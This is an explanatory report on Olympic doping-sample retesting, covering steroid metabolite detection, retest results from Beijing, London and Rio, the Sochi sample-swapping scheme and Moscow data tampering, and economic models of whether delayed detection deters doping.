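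Richard McLaren's investigation for WADA into Russian doping led to more retests. By March 2017 the IOC was retesting another 138 London samples from 111 athletes, according to IOC (2017), an earlier version of the fact sheet. The IOC also extended the retesting to every London sample from a Russian athlete.

When the ITA took over the programme, it assessed risk by considering the physical demands of the sport, the athlete's circumstances, the country's record and information from investigations (ITA, 2022). For Rio, it also asked laboratory and testing experts to compare the methods available in 2016 with current ones (ITA, 2023). Repeating the original analysis would use up urine for little benefit, so the ITA needed to know what a new test could add. It again gave priority to athletes who were still competing.

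The IOC does not publish its detailed plan for retesting because athletes who dope could learn from it. This makes sense while retests continue, but outsiders can't use the results to estimate how common doping was because they don't know how many samples came from each country or sport, or which drugs the laboratory looked for in each sample.

### Steroid traces that last for weeks

The body breaks a steroid down into chemicals called metabolites, which leave in the urine at different speeds. A test for a metabolite that disappears within a week will miss an athlete who stopped taking the drug ten days earlier, even though the athlete may still benefit from the extra muscle. If chemists later find a metabolite that lasts a month, they can look for it in the same stored urine.

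Oral turinabol (dehydrochloromethyltestosterone, or DHCMT) shows how much this can matter. East Germany gave it to athletes in its state doping programme from 1974 to 1989. Until 2010, laboratories worldwide seldom reported more than nine positives for it a year. Tim Sobolevsky and Grigory Rodchenkov, two chemists at the Moscow anti-doping laboratory, then identified several new metabolites of the drug, the most useful of which they called M3.

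Sobolevsky and Rodchenkov reported in *Long-term detection of dehydrochloromethyltestosterone* that their laboratory found 25 positives for the drug in 2011, after it began looking for the new metabolites in routine samples. Testing for one of the older metabolites would have revealed only four of these, and testing for another only one. By 1 September 2012 the laboratory had reported 28 more positives, most of them detectable only through M3.

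The laboratory detected M3 by gas chromatography with tandem mass spectrometry, which separates the chemicals in urine, breaks them into fragments and weighs the fragments. Unlike natural steroids, M3 contains chlorine, so a laboratory is unlikely to mistake it for one.

To see how long M3 lasted, the Moscow chemists gave one man a single capsule of a related steroid, sold as a food supplement, and collected his urine for 30 days. M3 peaked after two days and was still detectable at the end. One person taking a different drug is weak evidence for how long oral turinabol stays detectable. The first controlled trial to follow the new metabolites after a dose of oral turinabol was *Controlled administration of dehydrochloromethyltestosterone in humans* (Loke, de la Torre and colleagues, 2021), which gave five healthy men 5 mg each and collected their urine for 60 days.

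The last clearly positive sample came between 9.9 and 44.9 days after the dose, depending on the man. M3 worked as a long-term marker in four of the five men, but the fifth never had a detectable amount, and only a different metabolite revealed his use. In two others, a metabolite that chemists had known since the 1990s lasted longer than M3. A retest for M3 alone would miss some users, so laboratories need to look for all the known metabolites.

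Rodchenkov directed the Moscow laboratory and publicly admitted in 2016 that he had helped Russian athletes dope. His research also helped catch Russian athletes, who committed 18 of the 65 violations from the Beijing retests, more than athletes from any other country. His part in the doping scheme is a reason to want independent evidence for the test, which the later trial supplies.

When the Moscow chemists published their results, nobody had synthesised pure M3, so its proposed structure was tentative. *Unambiguous identification and characterization of a long‐term human metabolite of dehydrochloromethyltestosterone* (2018) describes how chemists synthesised eight candidates and compared them with the metabolite in urine. The comparison showed that the Moscow team had the orientation of one hydrogen atom wrong. By then the IOC had already decided most of the Beijing and London cases. The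 mistake does not in itself make those results wrong, because a laboratory could compare an athlete's sample directly with urine from someone who had taken the drug, without knowing the metabolite's exact structure.

Detection of stanozolol, another steroid, improved in a similar way. Before the body excretes a steroid, it often attaches a sugar acid to it. In *Expanding analytical possibilities concerning the detection of stanozolol misuse*, Schänzer, Guddat and colleagues (2013) looked for stanozolol metabolites with the sugar acid still attached, and could detect one of them up to 28 days after a dose. Over six months they tested 659 routine samples and found 85 positives, 72 of which their earlier methods would have missed. A positive rate of 13% is extremely high for routine testing, so these athletes were probably more likely than most to be doping, but the gain over the older methods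 is still clear. Göschl, Gmeiner and colleagues later checked the findings against pure reference chemicals and found that one metabolite remained detectable for up to 12 days and another for almost 28.

Sobolevsky and Rodchenkov (2012), in *Mass spectrometric description of novel oxymetholone and desoxymethyltestosterone metabolites*, extended the detection period for two other steroids from 5–7 days to at least 14. Athletes who stopped taking a steroid in time to pass the tests in Beijing or London had relied on the shorter periods.

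### What the retests found

The table lists positives and violations separately because an athlete can still contest a positive. A dash means the published totals do not include the figure.

| Programme | Samples retested | Result | Rate | Medals |
|---|---:|---|---:|---|
| Beijing, CERA tests, 2009 | — | 5 violations | — | 2 medallists disqualified |
| Beijing, first batch of 2016 | 454 | 31 positives | 6.8% | — |
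| Beijing, all retests | 1,053 | 65 violations | 6.2% | 41 medallists disqualified |
| London, to November 2017 | 584 | 44 cases | 7.5% | — |
| London, final count | 2,727 | 73 violations | 2.7% | 31 withdrawn, 46 reallocated |
| Rio, to March 2026 | — | 11 positives | — | 2 medallists tested positive |
| Australian samples, before Tokyo | 100 | 0 positives | 0% | — |

The five athletes caught by the CERA tests included Rashid Ramzi of Bahrain, who won the men's 1,500 metres, and two cyclists, Davide Rebellin and Stefan Schumacher. It is unclear from the IOC's figures whether its total of 1,053 Beijing samples includes these blood tests. If not, the rate for the later retests is 60 out of 1,053, or 5.7%.

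Athletics produced 30 of the Beijing violations and weightlifting 25. Most of the later cases involved steroids. One exception was the case of Cao Lei, a Chinese weightlifter who had won gold. The IOC disqualified her after she tested positive on retest for GHRP-2, a peptide that makes the body release growth hormone.

London's final count came in December 2022, more than ten years after the Games. According to the ITA, most of the 73 violations came to light because of the new steroid test. Of the 73, 36 were in weightlifting and 28 in athletics, and Russia had 21 and Belarus 11 (Sport Resolutions, 2022). More medals were reallocated than withdrawn because when a winner loses the gold, the next three athletes can all move up.

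The rates in the table depend heavily on how officials chose the samples. By November 2017 the IOC had selected 584 London samples and handled 44 cases, excluding five from a separate check on Russian athletes. The rest of the programme added 2,143 samples and 29 violations, including those five, a rate of about 1.4%. The true rate for the later samples may be even lower, because some of the 29 violations may have come from the first 584. The IOC had evidently picked many of the most suspicious samples first. The London programme retested a much larger share of its archive than the Beijing programme did, so London's overall rate of 2.7% does not show that doping was less common there.

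Some retests find no doping. Before the Tokyo Games, Australia's anti-doping agency retested 100 samples that potential Olympians and Paralympians had given between July 2013 and September 2016, and all were negative, according to Sport Integrity Australia's *No positive tests reported in the re-analysis of long-term storage samples*. If 6.8% of the samples had contained detectable drugs, as in the first Beijing batch of 2016, the chance of finding none in 100 would have been about one in 1,000. The chance would have been about 7% at London's rate of 2.7%, and about 37% at a rate of 1%. The result is reassuring but compatible with a small amount of doping, and no retest can rule out drugs that it does not detect.

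### The 11 positives from Rio

Christos Volikakis, a Greek track cyclist, was the first athlete to test positive in the Rio retests. In March 2024 the ITA (2024) announced that his sample contained a metabolite of LGD-4033, a drug that builds muscle as steroids do. Two weightlifters in the 77 kg class followed that July: Mohamed Mahmoud of Egypt, the bronze medallist, and Alexandru Spac of Moldova, who finished fifth. Seven more athletes brought the total to ten in January 2026.

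The seven athletes were four weightlifters, a wrestler, a judo competitor and a sprinter, according to AP's *Medalist among 7 athletes caught doping in fresh tests* (2026). Four had used methandienone, an old steroid also known as danabol, and two had used oral turinabol. The sprinter, Ivet Lalova of Bulgaria, tested positive for ostarine. The ITA (2026) described all seven findings as anabolic steroids, but ostarine, like LGD-4033, belongs to a group of drugs that have similar effects to steroids and a different chemical structure.

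The ITA called the programme near completion in January, but in March 2026 it announced an eleventh positive, from another Egyptian weightlifter. The ten-year deadline passed in August, so the retests can no longer lead to new cases. The ITA does not appear to have published a final report like the one for London, so the number of samples it retested is unknown.

Testers collected 6,130 samples at the 2024 Paris Games, 10% more than in Rio, according to The Star's *6,130 doping control samples collected at Paris Olympics* (2024). That suggests Rio produced about 5,600 samples that could have been retested, compared with about 4,800 tests in Beijing and 5,000 in London. Retests found violations in about 1.4% of all samples collected in Beijing and 1.5% of those from London, while Rio's 11 positives were 0.2% of its total.

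### Why Rio produced so few

Better testing at the Rio Games is the best-supported explanation for the small number of positive retests. According to the ITA, the steroid test behind most of London's retest positives was available to the Rio laboratory in 2016. Athletes with M3 in their urine could have tested positive then, so there were fewer of these cases for a retest to find. Most of the remaining positives needed further advances. The ITA does not describe these in detail, but chemists have kept finding better ways to detect methandienone, the drug in five of the 11 cases. *New Insights into the Metabolism of Methyltestosterone and Metandienone* (Loke, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes new metabolites, and *Annual Banned‐Substance Review 18th Edition* reports a study that followed the drug in men's urine for up to 60 days.

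Better tests do not explain why the total number of violations fell, however. Original tests and retests together produced 72 violations for Beijing and 82 for London, but Rio's total is at most 19 even if all 11 positives become violations. If as many athletes had arrived in Rio with these steroids in their bodies as in London, the new test should have caught dozens during the Games, but it did not.

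The total was lower partly because many likely offenders never reached Rio. Athletics barred almost the entire Russian team, and weightlifting barred all the Russians. The Beijing and London retests had also identified 98 athletes by July 2016, and national agencies and federations could use the new steroid test before the Games. But the bans on Russians cannot explain the whole difference, because athletes from other countries committed 52 of London's 73 violations.

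Athletes may also have changed what they took. The Moscow chemists published their results in 2012, and the first retest positives of 2016 came out before that year's Games. An athlete or doctor who followed the news could have seen that oral turinabol had become risky and stopped earlier or switched to a drug that clears the body within days, such as a small dose of testosterone or EPO. A retest would then find little, even if just as many athletes were doping. Some athletes did test positive for oral turinabol and methandienone, so this adaptation was far from complete.

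The ITA may also have retested fewer Rio samples, or selected them differently. If it retested about 410, 11 positives would match London's rate of 2.7%. If it retested 2,727, as for London, the rate would be 0.4%. Whether the rate of positives fell, and by how much, therefore depends on how many Rio samples were retested, which the ITA has not released.

Poor testing in Rio could also have left gaps in the archive. Bouchez and Guillou (2016), in *Aux Jeux de Rio, la grande passoire des contrôles antidopage*, summarised a critical report by independent observers. About 71% of the athletes gave no sample at the Games. Officials had intended to test the top five in every event, but did so only in some events in the sports with the highest risk of doping. Just before the opening ceremony, 4,125 of the athletes had not been tested that year, including 1,913 in the ten highest-risk sports.

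These failures limit what any retest could find, but they may not explain the difference between the Games. Testers collected more samples in Rio than in London, though they may have tested the wrong athletes. Athletes who had not been tested all year also had less reason to stop doping before they arrived, which should have made positives more likely.

The published results cannot show how much of the fall came from less doping and how much from athletes using drugs that are harder to detect, because both produce negative samples. Even a full list of the retested samples, with each athlete's sport and the drugs the laboratory looked for, would only partly solve this, because officials choose suspicious samples to retest. A fairer comparison would retest a random selection from each archive with the same methods. It is too late to bring cases this way for Beijing, London and Rio, but the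 comparison could still work as research if the laboratories have kept anonymous samples.

### Late medals and disputed traces

A retest can correct the results, but it can't give the other athletes another chance to compete. At the Rio Games, Ella Nelson of Australia missed the women's 200 metres final by one place. Lalova, who finished eighth in that final, was disqualified ten years later, but Nelson never raced at the Olympics again.

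Athletes who finished just outside the medals can receive one if a medallist is disqualified, but often after a long wait. The IOC considers each reallocation separately and acts only once the disqualified athlete has no appeals left. Ilya Ilin, a weightlifter from Kazakhstan, lost his gold medals from Beijing and London in November 2016. Artur Taymazov, a wrestler from Uzbekistan, lost his Beijing gold in 2017 and his London gold in 2019. The IOC now offers new medallists a choice of ceremonies, but they have already missed the original ceremony and any sponsorship or prize money that depended on being on the podium.

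In some events, several top finishers faced doping cases. Nijat Rahimov of Kazakhstan won the men's 77 kg weightlifting in Rio but later lost the title for a separate doping violation, as KSL's *Two weightlifters from 2016 Rio Olympics notified of adverse findings* notes. Mahmoud and Spac finished third and fifth in the same event. CAS disqualified Spac in May 2025, according to the ITA (2025). If Mahmoud also loses his result, the medals should go to the men who finished second, fourth and sixth. In the 94 kg class, the athletes who finished third and fifth both tested positive in 2026, so Sarat Sumpradit of Thailand, who finished fourth, could receive the bronze medal a decade late.

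A ban may have little practical effect by the time a sample is retested. Neither Mahmoud nor Spac was due to compete in Paris when their results came out. Besik Kudukhov, a Russian wrestler who won silver in London, had died before his retest, and the IOC closed the case. Aurimas Didzbalis of Lithuania, who won bronze in the 94 kg class in Rio, had already tested positive before the London Games and again in 2017, so his retest mainly affects the Rio results.

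More sensitive tests also make positives harder to interpret. A faint trace of a long-lasting metabolite may remain from a deliberate course of steroids weeks earlier, or it may come from a tiny amount taken by accident a day or two before. *Further Insights Into the Metabolism of LGD‐4033 in Human Urine* notes that athletes have challenged positives for several drugs by arguing accidental exposure. Possible sources include contaminated medicines and supplements, and intimate contact with someone who uses the drug. The paper describes another metabolite of LGD-4033 that can indicate recent use, which could help distinguish the two explanations.

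Volikakis's sample contained a metabolite of the same drug, but according to the UCI he accepted a three-year ban, so no tribunal had to decide how the metabolite got there. Proving an innocent source could only have shortened the ban, and he would have had to find the evidence more than seven years after giving the sample.

In the original work on oral turinabol, the Moscow chemists gave a volunteer a supplement that Russian shops sold without a prescription, and it produced M3 just as oral turinabol does. M3 is strong evidence that an athlete took a banned steroid of this type, but it does not show which product they took or how much. A laboratory also cannot reliably infer the size or date of a dose from a faint trace, because the men in the 2021 trial differed so much after the same dose.

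## Protecting the archive from tampering

Retesting a stored sample is only useful if the bottle still holds the athlete's original urine. At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, the host country's laboratory staff and security service replaced Russian athletes' urine inside sealed bottles thought to be tamper-proof. The swaps only became public in May 2016, when Rodchenkov, who had run both the Sochi and Moscow laboratories, described them to American journalists. Investigators then found physical proof of the swaps, but CAS cleared most of the athletes whom the IOC had punished. Computer records from the Moscow laboratory have since provided better evidence in some cases, although someone tampered with those too.

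### How the swaps worked

Russian officials first protected doped athletes by falsifying results. When the Moscow laboratory's initial screen suggested a drug, a go-between found out whose sample it was and the deputy sports minister decided whether to "save" the athlete. If he did, the laboratory stopped the analysis and entered a negative result in ADAMS, WADA's database. McLaren's investigation for WADA found more than 500 such false negatives (McLaren 2016, *The Independent Person 2nd Report*).

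This left the drug in the bottle, where another laboratory could find it. In autumn 2012 WADA told the Moscow laboratory to send 67 stored samples to Lausanne. Rodchenkov swapped or tampered with the urine in ten of the A bottles, but nobody in Moscow could open the B bottles. Russia's security service, the FSB, began working on how to open them and first removed the caps in February 2013. The laboratory rehearsed the swap that July at the international student games in Kazan.

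McLaren describes the procedure at Sochi:

1. Before the Games, athletes on a protected list gave clean urine several times. The Moscow laboratory checked that it contained no drugs, and the FSB kept it in freezers in a building beside the Sochi laboratory.
2. After giving a sample at the Games, the athlete photographed the doping control form and sent the picture to a sports official. This told the laboratory whose sample it had, which it is not supposed to know.
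3. Staff thawed some of the athlete's clean urine. If necessary, they added salt or water until its specific gravity, a measure of how concentrated it is, matched the figure on the form.
4. At night, after the foreign staff had left, an employee passed the A and B bottles through a hole in the wall to a room outside the secure area.
5. An FSB officer took the B bottles away and brought them back open. Rodchenkov's team replaced the urine and returned the closed bottles through the hole.

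Only one employee had access to the laboratory's B sample room. He was part of the scheme and carried the bottles out in his coat pocket. The FSB officer had security clearance because he was posing as a maintenance engineer.

### What the bottles revealed

None of the witnesses McLaren interviewed had seen the caps come off, so he asked an expert in tool marks to try opening some unused Sochi bottles. The expert opened and reclosed them without leaving damage that an untrained person would notice, but a microscope showed scratches inside the caps. When McLaren's team examined bottles from the Games, it found similar scratches on all 96 from protected Olympic athletes and on 18 of 21 from Paralympic athletes. Dried urine hid the inside of the other three caps.

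A test that is positive for almost every bottle needs a control, because ordinary handling might also scratch a cap. The best evidence comes from 26 samples that WADA took from the Moscow laboratory in December 2014, all from a list of samples Rodchenkov knew contained drugs. The expert found marks on 25. When he examined the other bottle, he did not know that Rodchenkov had told McLaren nobody had opened it. This made the test fair, though one bottle is a small control group. The marks are good evidence that someone forced a bottle open, but they can't show what was in it before or whether the athlete knew.

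Salt provided stronger evidence, but in far fewer cases. An accredited laboratory in London measured the salt in the Sochi samples, and a kidney specialist reviewed the results. He concluded that eight samples had salt levels outside the range possible in a healthy person's urine, six above it and two below. No ordinary mistake in handling would explain this. All eight bottles also had marks on their caps. But these were only 8 of 96 samples. The swappers did not need to add much salt when the clean urine was already about as concentrated as the original, so a normal salt level did not clear an athlete.

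DNA tests could not usually reveal a swap at Sochi, since the new urine came from the same athlete. They were more useful for athletes, including women's ice hockey players, who had little or no clean urine in the freezers because officials had added them to the protected list at the last minute. McLaren's team tested samples from 12 such athletes and found male DNA in two of the women's samples.

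In Moscow later that year, the laboratory sometimes used another person's urine or a mixture of two people's urine. One male skater's sample from October 2014 contained DNA that did not match the three samples he had given at Sochi. To make similar comparisons for other athletes, McLaren's team had to search for samples they had given elsewhere, and found some in Stockholm, Cologne and Lausanne. Without those foreign archives, urine from a stranger of the same sex could have passed as the athlete's own.

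### Why most of the athletes won their appeals

The IOC disqualified 43 Russian athletes from the Sochi Games and banned them from the Olympics for life. All but one appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), which postponed the hearings of three biathletes and heard the other 39 cases together in January 2018. On 1 February, it announced that it had cleared 28 athletes for lack of evidence and restored their results (CAS, 2018). It upheld the violations of the other 11 but replaced their life bans with exclusion from the 2018 Winter Games.

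In April, the Court of Arbitration for Sport (2018) published its reasons for ruling against Aleksandr Zubkov, a bobsledder, and in favor of Alexander Legkov, a cross-country skier. The panel said the IOC had to show that each athlete had personally and knowingly helped swap his own urine, and that proof of a swapping scheme was not enough.

Zubkov's samples contained more salt than human urine can, so someone had tampered with them. They also contained his DNA, so the replacement urine was his. He had no plausible explanation for either fact. The panel concluded that he had provided clean urine before the Games so that others could replace his samples with it. Neither result alone would have supported that conclusion, because the salt did not show whose urine it was, and an untouched sample would also contain his DNA.

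The Sports Integrity Initiative (2018), a news site, explains that Legkov's samples did not contain impossible levels of salt. That left the IOC with circumstantial evidence, which the panel found too weak to make up for the lack of direct evidence.

Unlike Zubkov's samples, the female hockey players' samples contained male DNA, which is very clear proof of tampering but poor evidence that the athletes helped, because the replacement urine was at least partly someone else's. Rodchenkov thought the FSB might have supplied urine from other athletes for players who had banked none of their own. An official could also add athletes to the protected list at her own discretion. An athlete's place on the list therefore shows that officials meant to protect her, but not necessarily that she had agreed to it.

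Investigators can prove a scheme and still lose individual cases. Suppose they could show that 35 of the 39 athletes had knowingly taken part, but not which 35. That would prove the scheme, but punishing everyone would mean punishing four innocent people. McLaren wrote that he had not assessed whether the evidence was sufficient to prove a violation by any individual, and expected sports federations to take up the cases. CAS said that its job was to judge 39 individuals, not to decide whether there had been a scheme.

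The IOC said it regretted "very much" that the CAS panels had not taken the proven manipulation into account, according to RTÉ's *CAS clears 28 banned Russian athletes*. It still refused to invite the cleared athletes to the 2018 Games. CAS then rejected challenges from 47 Russian athletes and coaches seeking to take part, as SBS's *CAS dismisses 47 appeals from Russian athletes, coaches* reported. The IOC could therefore refuse to invite an athlete even when the evidence was too weak to support a ban.

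In 2020, CAS ruled on the three biathletes, all of whom had been on the protected list. Investigators had found scratches on bottles from each of them. The Sports Integrity Initiative (2020) says that CAS was again reluctant to support a doping sanction on evidence that an athlete *may* have doped.

### Destroying samples and altering data in Moscow

After Sochi, the Moscow laboratory routinely swapped samples. About once a month, an FSB team opened the B bottles of leading athletes, usually between 5 and 20 at a time. For less prominent athletes, the laboratory reported a false negative and kept the sample for the required 90 days before destroying it.

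In December 2014 a German television documentary about doping in Russian athletics put this system at risk. On 9 December WADA told the laboratory to keep its samples, but according to McLaren the instruction covered only those from 10 September onwards. WADA planned a surprise inspection, but its inspectors needed visas, so the sports ministry knew by 11 December that they were coming. The FSB team opened bottles the next day. Rodchenkov also had 1,417 older samples destroyed. When the inspectors arrived on 17 December, they found about 3,000 samples in a store that could hold 8,000 to 10,000.

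The laboratory's internal database, known as the LIMS, listed the results of each test, including suspicious screens that the laboratory had never reported. In October 2017 a whistleblower gave WADA a copy covering January 2012 to August 2015. WADA wanted the original database and the instruments' raw readings to confirm which results were truly positive. Russian authorities had refused access for years, saying that investigators had sealed the laboratory for a criminal case.

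In September 2018 WADA lifted its suspension of RUSADA, the Russian anti-doping agency, on condition that WADA receive authentic data by the end of the year. Its experts finally copied more than 23 terabytes in January 2019. The award in the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS 2020/O/6689 WADA v. RUSADA* (2020) lists what WADA alleged had happened to this material first, including:

- deleted records and database backups
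- back-dated files
- formatted disks
- commands missing from the logs that recorded what users had done.

WADA could compare the whistleblower's copy with the one it later obtained from Moscow. A difference between the two would show only that someone had changed at least one of them, so the traces left on the Moscow disks also mattered in working out which. A hash (a short digital fingerprint of a file) stored outside Russia in 2015 would have made the comparison much simpler.

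RUSADA blamed the differences on routine maintenance and an unstable computer system, but the panel had no doubt that they were deliberate. WADA (2021) reports that the panel found "sophisticated and brazen" changes made both before WADA's visit and while its team was copying the data. Someone had also planted forged messages in the database to make it look as though Rodchenkov and his colleague Sobolevsky had extorted money from athletes. All this happened while the laboratory was supposedly a crime scene under the control of a Russian federal police agency, so sealing it had kept WADA out without protecting the evidence.

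WADA did not accuse RUSADA of altering the data, and everyone agreed that the agency had no control over the laboratory. The panel still held RUSADA responsible, because otherwise any government could tamper with evidence and have its anti-doping agency claim innocence. The panel barred the Russian flag from the Olympics and world championships for two years, instead of the four WADA had requested, and allowed Russian athletes to compete only as neutrals. RUSADA (2021) called the findings on data manipulation flawed and one-sided but decided not to appeal.

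The case did not cover the Sochi scheme itself, because WADA's rules for punishing a national agency in this way took effect in April 2018 and could not apply to earlier conduct. Altering the data was a new offence that WADA could prosecute.

### The four rowers

Anti-doping bodies can still use the Moscow data to sanction athletes. On 13 April 2026, the CAS Anti-Doping Division found that four Russian rowers, Vladislav Ryabtsev, Denis Kleshnev, Vyacheslav Mikhaylevskiy and Sergej Fedorovtsev, had used steroids in 2014. The International Testing Agency (ITA) made the decision public on 27 November in *The ITA acknowledges the CAS ADD decision sanctioning four rowers*. The ITA had based the charges on the laboratory database and McLaren's reports rather than on a new analysis of the rowers' urine.

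The records showed trenbolone, methenolone and oxandrolone in samples from June and July 2014. Those are the steroids in the cocktail that Rodchenkov developed for Russian athletes. The ITA charged the rowers with using banned substances rather than with having them present in a sample, so it did not need a formal positive finding from the laboratory.

This evidence was more direct than most of what the IOC had against the Sochi athletes. A test record can show which drug was in a particular athlete's urine, while a scratched cap shows only that someone opened a bottle. Such a record may still be reliable despite the tampering, because the people who altered the database were mostly trying to remove evidence of doping and had little reason to invent a positive result for a Russian rower. But they did forge messages to incriminate Rodchenkov and Sobolevsky, so a tribunal can't assume that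 every damaging entry is genuine. It needs to check entries against the whistleblower's copy, the instrument readings or another independent source. Some athletes may also have escaped punishment because their records were deleted.

The decision came exactly five years after the ITA notified the rowers in April 2021, and almost 12 years after the first samples. Three of the four rowers received bans of two years and three months, which ran from the date of notification and so had already ended in July 2023. The fourth, Fedorovtsev, received no ban. All four lost their results from the summer of 2014 to the end of 2015. When the ITA announced the decision, it said the decision could still be appealed.

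### Making an archive harder to corrupt

The Moscow laboratory's main weakness was that people working for the tested side controlled the samples, records and tests. Rodchenkov published better ways to detect steroids while secretly designing a drug cocktail that would leave the body quickly. Before the 2012 London Olympics, his laboratory privately tested athletes to make sure they would pass at the Games. Keeping a detection method secret does not protect it if someone in the laboratory is helping athletes evade it.

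The ITA's central store, which opened after these events, gives sports bodies an independent place to keep samples, but it protects only those they choose to send. The laboratory standard for 2027 sets a three-month minimum for keeping negative urine samples, about the same as the 90 days that Rodchenkov relied on in 2014. A corrupt laboratory could therefore still destroy most of the evidence on schedule unless someone had asked it to keep the samples longer. WADA's power to take samples without notice is also less useful where its inspectors need visas.

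Keeping a second copy in another country would make tampering much harder. At Sochi the A and B bottles were in the same building, and the same people swapped the contents of both. Storing the B bottles abroad would have stopped this, but it would have meant more shipping and more chances for a sample to get lost or too warm. Data is far easier to store abroad. WADA got the whistleblower's copy by luck, but a laboratory could automatically send its database and instrument readings abroad every day.

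Manufacturers also need to have people try to defeat their seals. Berlinger, the Swiss company that made the Sochi bottles, said after McLaren's first report that it regularly reviewed its kits and had them tested independently, in a statement quoted by the anonymous wiki Citizens Commission. Those checks had not prevented the FSB from finding a way to open the bottles.

Records can also preserve evidence after a laboratory has destroyed the sample. In February 2014 a leading Russian woman in athletics gave a sample with an abnormally high ratio, above 6, of testosterone to epitestosterone, a related natural steroid. The Moscow laboratory reported the ratio to ADAMS as 1.3 and later destroyed the sample. McLaren's team found the true figure in the laboratory's own database. Such a record cannot fully replace the urine, however, because a laboratory needs the sample to run a new kind of test.

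## Whether the prospect of later detection deters

Sports bodies store samples partly in the hope that fear of a later test will stop athletes from doping. When the ITA launched the Rio retests, it said such programmes provide "an additional layer of doping deterrence". Kuuranne and Saugy (2016), in *Retesting the anti-doping samples*, note that retesting has "always" been described this way. Surveys suggest that athletes would take a likely retest seriously, but less so than a likely positive test at the event itself. Nobody has measured whether storage reduces doping in practice.

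### The value of a delayed penalty

An athlete who is tempted to dope can compare the gain with the expected penalty:

expected penalty = S × (p0 + (1 − p0) × p1 × d^t)

S is the size of the penalty, p0 is the chance that the first test catches the athlete, and p1 is the chance that a retest t years later does. The retest matters only if the first test missed the drug, which happens with probability 1 − p0. The yearly discount factor, d, measures how much the athlete cares about the future. At d = 0.8, a penalty one year away weighs 80% as much as the same penalty today, and one two years away weighs 64%.

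Suppose the first test has a 5% chance of catching the athlete and a retest after eight years has a 30% chance.

| Discount factor (d) | Weight of a penalty after 8 years | Retest term | Expected penalty, as a share of S |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 (no discounting) | 1.00 | 0.285 | 0.335 |
| 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.189 | 0.239 |
| 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.048 | 0.098 |

Without stored samples, doping is worthwhile for an athlete if the gain exceeds 5% of the penalty. Storing samples raises that threshold to about 24% for a patient athlete but only 10% for an impatient one.

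A 30% chance of later detection is a high estimate. To catch someone, an organisation has to keep the sample, choose it for retesting and have a method that finds the drug. The IOC retested about 22% of its Beijing samples, so even a perfect method would have given the average doped athlete there a p1 of only 0.22. Medallists faced a higher risk because the IOC gave them priority.

The late penalty may also be smaller than S. A 24-year-old elite athlete may expect to retire by 32, when a ban would no longer matter much. Wu (2019) makes this point about bans in *Three Essays on Unethical Behaviour and Deterrence Mechanisms in Contests* and adds that delay also weakens the threat of losing prize money and sponsors. If the late penalty is half the size of the immediate one, the impatient athlete's total falls from 0.098 to 0.074.

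Waiting longer to retest gives chemists time to improve their methods, but athletes give a later penalty less weight. If p1 starts at zero and rises by the same amount each year, the retest term is greatest after −1/ln(d) years. That is about four and a half years at d = 0.8, and more than 19 at d = 0.95. The best time to retest is therefore much earlier for deterring impatient athletes than for catching them. *The impact of sample retention and further analysis on doping behavior* (Westmattelmann, Sprenger and colleagues, 2025) cites game-theoretic work that also finds a retesting schedule that minimises doping. That work concludes that a planned schedule deters more than random retests.

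### Certainty, speed and severity

Research on crime distinguishes the certainty, speed and severity of punishment. In the formula, doubling the penalty has nearly the same effect as doubling both chances of being caught, if those chances are fairly small. Real offenders do not seem to behave this way. Criminologists have generally found that a higher chance of being caught deters more than a harsher sentence.

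Lauritzen and Solheim (2024), in *The purpose and effectiveness of doping testing in sport*, cite an estimate that people must believe they have at least a 30% chance of punishment before the threat deters them. In the example above, the chance is 33.5% if the athlete ignores the delay. But storing samples makes punishment slower as well as more certain, and Lauritzen and Solheim also stress speed, because an offender needs to connect the punishment with the offence.

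Wu suggests putting part of athletes' earnings into a pension fund and paying it out some time after they retire, provided they have never been caught doping. The amount at stake would grow during a career, whereas a ban matters less as retirement approaches. Sports bodies could also delay the payment until they had finished retesting.

Wu compared this scheme with fines and bans in a laboratory experiment in which groups of three people competed at adding up numbers and could "dope" to improve their results. Wu set the same expected loss from being caught for all three penalties. The pension scheme reduced cheating clearly more than bans did and slightly more than fines did. But the experiment did not include delayed detection, so it does not show that the scheme would make people take a distant retest more seriously.

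### Announcing a test or concealing it

An undisclosed method leaves athletes unsure of p1, but uncertainty alone does not change the expected penalty. An athlete who thinks p1 is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5 should act as if it were 0.3. Secrecy adds to deterrence for such an athlete only if it raises their average estimate of p1. Athletes who dislike unknown odds may be more cautious, while optimists may assume that no test exists.

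An agency with a new test can say nothing, reveal how the test works, or announce only that it has tests athletes do not know about. In a simple example, 1,000 athletes would all dope if there were no testing, and their gains from doping are spread evenly between zero and the full penalty. The old tests catch 5% of dopers, and the new test raises this to 40%. Athletes who learn how the new test works switch to a drug it can't detect.

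| What the agency announces | Chance of being caught that athletes expect | Athletes who dope | Athletes caught |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 5% | 950 | 380 |
| That unknown tests exist | 20% | 800 | 320 |
| How the new test works | 5% | 950 | about 48 |

The figures are invented, but they show why an agency might announce that it has secret tests while withholding the details. The announcement leads some athletes to stop doping, so the agency catches fewer than it would by saying nothing. Revealing the details is the worst choice in this example because athletes can easily switch drugs. If they had no good substitute, revealing the details could deter many of them.

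The 20% in the second row depends on athletes believing the agency. An agency with no new test could make the same announcement, so athletes have reason to ignore it until somebody gets caught. The CERA cases of 2008 gave them a reason to believe it. An agency can keep a test secret at first and publicise the results afterwards, which deters less doping in the first year but makes the threat more believable later.

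Publicity does less harm when samples are stored, because athletes cannot change samples that are already in the freezer, although those who have not yet given one can still adapt. Westmattelmann and colleagues advise anti-doping organisations to tell athletes about storage periods, retesting procedures and advances in detection. Organisations can safely publish the first two in general terms, but details of a new detection method may help dopers more than they help the organisations.

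Outsiders also need to know that testing takes place. *Nobody's Innocent* (Buechel, Emrich and Pohlkamp, 2016) adds customers to a game between athletes and an event organiser who decides whether to test them. If customers boycott a sport after a scandal, the organiser has a reason not to look for doping. In this model, openness about tests is necessary but not sufficient to solve the problem. An agency could provide much of this openness by publishing how many samples it retested and what it found, without revealing its methods in advance.

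### What athletes say would stop them

Few people will admit that they might dope, so researchers usually ask about a hypothetical athlete. In *Effects of situational costs and benefits on projected doping likelihood*, Ring, Kavussanu and colleagues (2018) asked 210 British athletes about "Jo", who plays their sport at their level and is considering a banned drug. The athletes rated how likely Jo was to take it in 23 situations, from 1 (not at all likely) to 7 (very likely).

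| | Low chance of detection | High chance of detection | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| At the event | 4.48 | 1.36 | 3.12 |
| Later, from a stored sample | 3.93 | 1.55 | 2.38 |

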